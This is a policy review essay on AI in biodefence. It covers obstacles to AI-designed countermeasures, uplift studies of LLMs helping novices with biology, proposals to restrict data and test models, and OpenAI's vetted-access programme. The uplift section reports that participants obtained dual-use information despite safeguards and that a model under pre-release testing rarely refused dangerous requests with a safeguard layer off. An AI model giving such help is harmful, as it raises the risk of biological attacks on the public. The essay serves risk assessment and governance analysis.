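Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026) make the Johns Hopkins center's fullest argument about response in *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*. Companies prefer to develop drugs for predictable diseases with steady demand, and biological threats have neither quality. Researchers already use AI to design antibodies and screen millions of small molecules. Biodefence has been slower to benefit, which Adalja and colleagues attribute largely to problems with data. The data that models need is scattered among companies, universities, the National Institutes of Health, the military and the national laboratories. Much of it is never shared outside the organisation that produced it, including the results of failed experiments, from which a model could learn what doesn't work.

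They list eight obstacles. They do not assign a remedy to each, but the remedies they discuss fit roughly as follows:

| Obstacle | Remedy discussed |
|---|---|
| Fragmented data | A single entry point run by the Department of Energy, national data standards, and automated laboratories that produce standardised results |
| Inaccessible company data | A national AI resource that combines public and private contributions, as a partial answer |
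| Barriers between civilian, defence and intelligence agencies | National laboratories as hosts for sensitive and classified data |
| Too little secure computing | The national laboratories' supercomputers |
| Limited trust and validation | Shared validation frameworks and criteria for data quality |
| No clear regulatory path for computer-based evidence | Standards developed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with defence and research agencies |
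| Workforce gaps | None in particular |
| Dual-use risks | Controlled access to the riskiest data |

Several of the remedies for fragmented data come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The remedy for company data is the weakest, because Adalja and colleagues ask how to protect proprietary information while making progress but do not say why a firm would share results that cost it millions. They also want better data from outbreaks of lethal diseases such as Nipah, which often occur in remote places, and suggest collecting it with portable diagnostics and automatic monitoring rather than large field teams.

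AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, supports the argument that data is the main constraint. It learned from a few hundred thousand structures in a shared public database, and few diseases have anything comparable. But Adalja and colleagues offer no measurement that compares better data with better models, and neither may address the slowest step. They quote a former head of the drug company Sanofi, who said that AI was cutting preclinical discovery times by 30–50%. If discovery takes three years of a ten-year project, that saves 0.9 to 1.5 years, or 9–15% of the total. Clinical trials and manufacturing take up much of the rest.

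According to the National Academies, scientists published the structure of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein six weeks after its genetic sequence, and AI could now predict a similar structure in hours. Saving those six weeks would have made a modest difference, because the first vaccines took most of a year to reach emergency authorisation. Developers could move fast because researchers had studied a related coronavirus, MERS, for years and had found changes that hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. AI could save far more time with a virus family that nobody has studied so closely, provided the data exist. This is the best argument for a plan that Adalja and colleagues praise. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition that aims to develop a vaccine within 100 days, is building datasets for whole virus families in advance.

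The National Academies also say defenders have an advantage, because turning a computer design into a therapeutic antibody means making a single protein, which is much easier than producing a working virus from a design. This partly answers the worry that AI in biology favours attackers, although a defender must still show that the antibody is safe and works. For some threats, testing this in people would be unethical, so the FDA accepts animal studies instead. Adalja and colleagues describe these studies as slow, expensive and often a poor guide to human immunity, and hope computer simulations will reduce the need for them.

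In 2025 the National Academies made recommendations that overlap with the center's. They want federal agencies to fund AI design tools for countermeasures and to build surveillance networks with partners abroad. They also propose a public–private partnership, modelled partly on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership would give researchers continuous access to AI tools and computing, and the government could activate it quickly in an emergency. The Academies mention attribution only in passing, noting that records of DNA orders can help trace a source.

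Attribution has a much larger place in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The commission is a group of former senior US policymakers, now based at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In July 2026 it made AI the sixteenth priority in a technology programme it first published in 2021. Besides surveillance and countermeasures, the commission calls for reference databases, methods for identifying the laboratory of origin, and software that can tell natural sequences from AI-generated ones. It also wants developers to be able to watermark the output of biological design tools. Watermarks would help with accidents and careless misuse, but less with a determined attacker, who could use a tool that doesn't add them. The commission notes that people can download and modify open models beyond any company's control.

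The commission's list of priorities is more developed than its evidence for the benefits. It cites OpenAI's announcements about OpenAI's own life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, to support the claim that biological models can sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. It does not set a budget or say which investments should come first. It agrees with Adalja and colleagues that the datasets, test facilities and trained people have to be in place before a crisis.

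## Helping defenders without helping attackers: misuse rules and restricted access

Because better AI for biology helps both attackers and defenders, Chen and colleagues want researchers to work out which biological capabilities are safe for an AI system to have, and they call for safety standards for models that could increase biological risk. They also ask for forecasts that would show defenders which protective work is most urgent. They hope that developers will eventually hold back systems with unsafe biological capabilities while other systems work continually on defence.

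### Does biology favour the attacker?

The usual objection is that defence cannot keep up, because an attacker chooses the pathogen, the time and the place, while defenders have to prepare for many possibilities. This is most convincing for defences aimed at a single pathogen, such as a vaccine, because the attacker can pick a different one. It is less convincing for clean indoor air and good respirators, which protect people against almost anything airborne, even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Redesigning the pathogen does little to get around them. But someone has to pay for them and put them in place in advance, which AI can do little to help with.

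Some of the most valuable defensive work needs dangerous knowledge, even if, as Chen and colleagues reply, much defensive work does not. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to know what makes a sequence dangerous, and a vaccine developer may need to know how a virus escapes immunity.

Capabilities are also hard to sort into safe and unsafe because many of the relevant skills are ordinary. Growing cells in a dish is routine in vaccine research, and a model that refused to explain it would be useless to thousands of laboratories. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, journalists Bettelheim and Owens (2026) point out that guardrails are also hard to design without knowing how some AI systems will act. Much of the later policy work therefore tries to sort the data that models learn from, or the people who may use them.

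### What the uplift studies found

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The evidence conflicted when Chen and colleagues wrote their report. They cited two studies in which AI at least somewhat improved people's attempts to plan biological attacks, and two reports of no effect.

Weak study designs explain part of the conflict. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a 2023 classroom exercise showed that chatbots could give non-scientists dual-use information. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well. Early tests of GPT-4 had a control group but few participants, and they found no statistically significant effect. Trials that small can easily miss a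 real effect, so readers may interpret the same data as either "some help" or "no effect".

Two larger experiments with the models of mid-2025 gave very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training but were new to biology, worked under one condition or the other. The eight sets of tasks included hard multiple-choice questions and programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four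 task sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either LLMs and the internet or the internet alone for eight weeks. Participants attempted five hands-on tasks resembling work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the separate programs that detect dangerous requests, so blocking by those programs does not explain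 the result.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of the effect well. Its confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though the range still included the possibility of no improvement. People with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

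Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work, was just part of the explanation. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with LLMs had reached the hands-on stage with the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. From laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts, the researchers, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, concluded that only 29 of the 56 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models had misled many of the others, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

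So the laboratory result is weak reassurance about current systems. People with basic university training in biology may also be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Defenders should benefit for the same reason, since most have at least that much training, but neither experiment measured how much defenders gain.

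In the 2025 study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if LLMs could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if companies kept their models proprietary and well protected, and if screening of DNA orders became mandatory. These numbers are educated guesses about an event with hardly any precedent, but the experts thought fairly ordinary safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

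### The Johns Hopkins position: test for pandemics first

On 29 November 2023, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought 51 people together in Washington to discuss what the law should require of AI developers. They came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the US and UK governments, and from universities and nonprofits. The meeting had no connection with Chen and colleagues' report. The center published its conclusions in *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), and says they are its own views, not a consensus of the participants.

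Its first conclusion was that governments and developers should start with the risk that AI helps someone create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, whether by accident or on purpose. Weapons that do not spread from person to person could also kill many people, but an uncontrollable outbreak could kill people worldwide. A narrow priority also makes testing more practical, because expert evaluators are scarce and a developer can test for a short list of dangerous capabilities more thoroughly than for every possible misuse of biology.

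The center wanted the US government to forbid the release of a highly capable new model until evaluators had tested it for pandemic risks and the developer had dealt with any they found. The evaluators would include independent ones with expertise in biology. They would also consider how the model's abilities might grow after release, since users can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Developers would report incidents without having to admit fault, and the government would carry out spot checks.

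Congress would also define a standard of care. Developers that fell below it would be liable for harm, while those that followed responsible practices would get some protection. The center suggested considering strict liability for catastrophes, under which a company pays even if it was not negligent. This gives companies a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of. But a company can't pay for a pandemic that costs more than it is worth, so liability can supplement testing but hardly replace it.

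The center acknowledged in 2023 that it was unclear how much these models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It still wanted mandatory measures, along with continuing research to keep the rules from slowing beneficial uses unnecessarily. Later experiments fit this cautious position fairly well, since they found a large effect on computer-based tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory.

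### Restricting a narrow band of data

The 2023 meeting focused on LLMs and similar general models, while a 2026 proposal deals with biological AI models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* describes the proposal, a framework by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University, including Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center. More than 100 researchers have endorsed it.

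Most biological data would stay open. The restrictions would cover the small share of data that substantially increases the potential for misuse, such as datasets that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Legitimate researchers could still use these data, much as they can use sensitive health records, but nobody could download them anonymously. Governments would review the restrictions regularly as the science changed.

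Some developers already voluntarily leave virus data out of training. But if they publish the model, someone else can fine-tune it on virus data from the internet. Restricting access to the data prevents this, but only for data that are not yet public, because nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it.

The plan also assumes that a model without the restricted data will lack the dangerous ability. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* lists as an open question how well a model trained without viral sequences generalises to viruses. If it generalises well, the restrictions will achieve less than intended. They also hinder defenders. Vaccine designers want data that show how a virus escapes immunity, and countermeasure research is already short of data, so the scheme will work much better if approval takes days rather than months.

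### The rules that exist

Governments have adopted some of these ideas, though not necessarily because the center proposed them. The 2023 US Executive Order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research regulates experiments rather than the release of AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models could help with biological weapons, but does not require them to pass a test before release.

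The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. These requirements resemble the center's programme of testing and incident reporting, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Specialised biological models may not be covered because they are not general-purpose.

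The data framework has no legal force of its own. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) still made recommendations on biological data, biological AI tools and DNA order screening, with a separate appendix on liability for AI models. In the US, much of the decision about who may use a powerful biological model is therefore left to the company that built it.

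### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI's programme is a detailed example of how a company makes that decision. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for biology and drug discovery, which OpenAI limited to approved business customers in the US. On 29 May 2026, the company added a defensive programme, which it describes in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

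Through the programme, OpenAI pays for access and gives launch support to developers of defensive tools, who may come from universities, nonprofits, companies or government-affiliated bodies anywhere in the world. It also offers the model to selected teams in the US government and allied institutions. Intended uses include modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening DNA orders and developing countermeasures.

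The first partners have a wide range of projects. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for software that judges DNA orders by what the sequence does, which could catch new designs that match no known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help scientists choose better candidates for countermeasures. The vaccine coalition CEPI has access for its work on epidemic vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which is separate from the Center for Health Security, plans to use the model to screen enzymes for treatments and to characterise emerging threats. Some of this work needs knowledge that could also help an attacker, which is a good reason not to offer the same tool to everyone.

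OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind applicants to do research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier offers stronger models and requires a further review. Approval covers only internal work, so a customer may not build the model into a product for outsiders. This could be a problem for a company that wants to sell a screening service, because it could use the model to develop the service but, under the general rules, not to run it.

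OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (4 June 2026) places the programme within a wider five-part strategy: trusted access, countermeasures, early warning, preparedness and response, and measurement of results. OpenAI can monitor users and narrow or withdraw their access. A footnote rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, as US policy defines it. The company promises to measure both misuse risks and defensive benefits, and to publish high-level findings where this would not spread dangerous information.

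OpenAI does not explain in the announcement or the plan how its reviewers judge an applicant, how many they have approved or rejected, or what kind of activity causes a user to lose access. The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets. OpenAI writes that its work should be judged by results such as earlier warnings and better countermeasures, but without a baseline nobody will be able to tell how much the programme contributed.

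The scheme meets some of the requests that Chen and colleagues made of AI developers in 2024:

| Request in 2024 | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|
| Help biosecurity researchers as soon as possible | Sponsored access for tool developers and access for selected government teams |
| Prepare training data for biosecurity | No such work in the announcement or action plan |
| Improve tools through user feedback and evaluation | Promised, with pilots and expert review |
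| Hold back unsafe biological capabilities | Restricted access, monitoring and a ban on some uses |
| Avoid speeding up dual-use expertise in general | A general life-science model, also sold for drug discovery |

The last row shows the biggest difference. OpenAI built a strong general model for biology and then tried to give defenders an advantage by controlling who uses it.

### The case for vetted access, and the objections

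The conference paper *Position* argues that restricting the release of specialised biological models does society little harm, because only a small community of researchers legitimately needs them. Restricting a chatbot would do more harm because hundreds of millions of people have a good use for it.

Whether restriction is better than open release depends on four quantities. Let B be the harm that defenders would prevent if everyone had the model, and H the harm that attackers would add. Let d be the share of the benefit that survives under restricted access, and a the share of the harm that still gets through. Restriction is better when

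(1 − a) × H > (1 − d) × B

If vetting keeps 80% of the benefit and lets through 30% of the harm, restricted access is better than unrestricted access whenever the harm from unrestricted access (H) is more than 29% of its benefit (B). If attackers have a nearly equivalent open model, so that 95% of the harm gets through, H has to be more than four times B. Nobody knows these numbers. Most of the criticism of restricted access is about the share of the benefit it keeps (d) or the share of the harm it lets through (a).

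**Companies choose the defenders.** A company can reject an applicant for poor reasons or favour customers who pay well. It also writes its own rules on misuse. Physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five worrying cases that Anthropic had found and blocked voluntarily, and argues that there are no legal guardrails. California and the EU do have rules, so her claim is too sweeping, but no existing law would have decided these cases for Anthropic. The best argument for company control is that a company can see what users do and cut them off within minutes. A government could leave that monitoring and blocking to the company and still set the criteria for access, require figures on approvals and give rejected applicants an independent appeal.

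Outside testing already provides some oversight of the models themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of an OpenAI model that rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when tested with an outer layer of safeguards switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout. Such tests can find a weak safeguard, but they do not check whether the company has chosen its users well.

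**Poorer countries may be left out.** GPT-Rosalind began as a US-only product and became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Rosalind Biodefense accepted applicants from all countries from the start, and sponsorship removes the price barrier. But the academic offer announced in October 2026, in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, is only for US universities. A hospital laboratory in a country where Nipah breaks out may struggle to prove that it has secure systems and formal oversight, even though it could be the first to see a new disease. Partners such as CEPI could vouch for such laboratories or run the model for them. Lowering the security requirements would be worse, because a stolen account is equally dangerous wherever it comes from.

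Vetted people can misuse their access. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Suppose a company approves 200 organisations with 50 users each, and one person in 100,000 would misuse the model. The chance that the 10,000 users include at least one such person is about 10%. Among 100 million users, there would be about 1,000 such people. Vetting therefore helps a great deal, but the real chance could be higher than 10% because people with bad intentions have a reason to apply, so monitoring users after approval matters as much as screening applicants.

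**Open-weight models get around the controls.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Chen and colleagues noted this problem in 2024. Developers sometimes argue that one more release adds little risk if a similar model is already available. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection ran a small trial to check whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant, but such a small trial cannot rule out a meaningful difference. Also, if every developer uses the latest rival as its baseline, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

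Restricting access can still give defenders time before open models catch up. Six months may be enough to build better screening software, but it is far too short to develop and test a vaccine from scratch. The programme should therefore favour tools that defenders can deploy quickly, and it should not rely on access controls alone. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for several layers of protection before AI-enabled weapons become a proven threat. Screening DNA orders is a particularly useful layer because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used.
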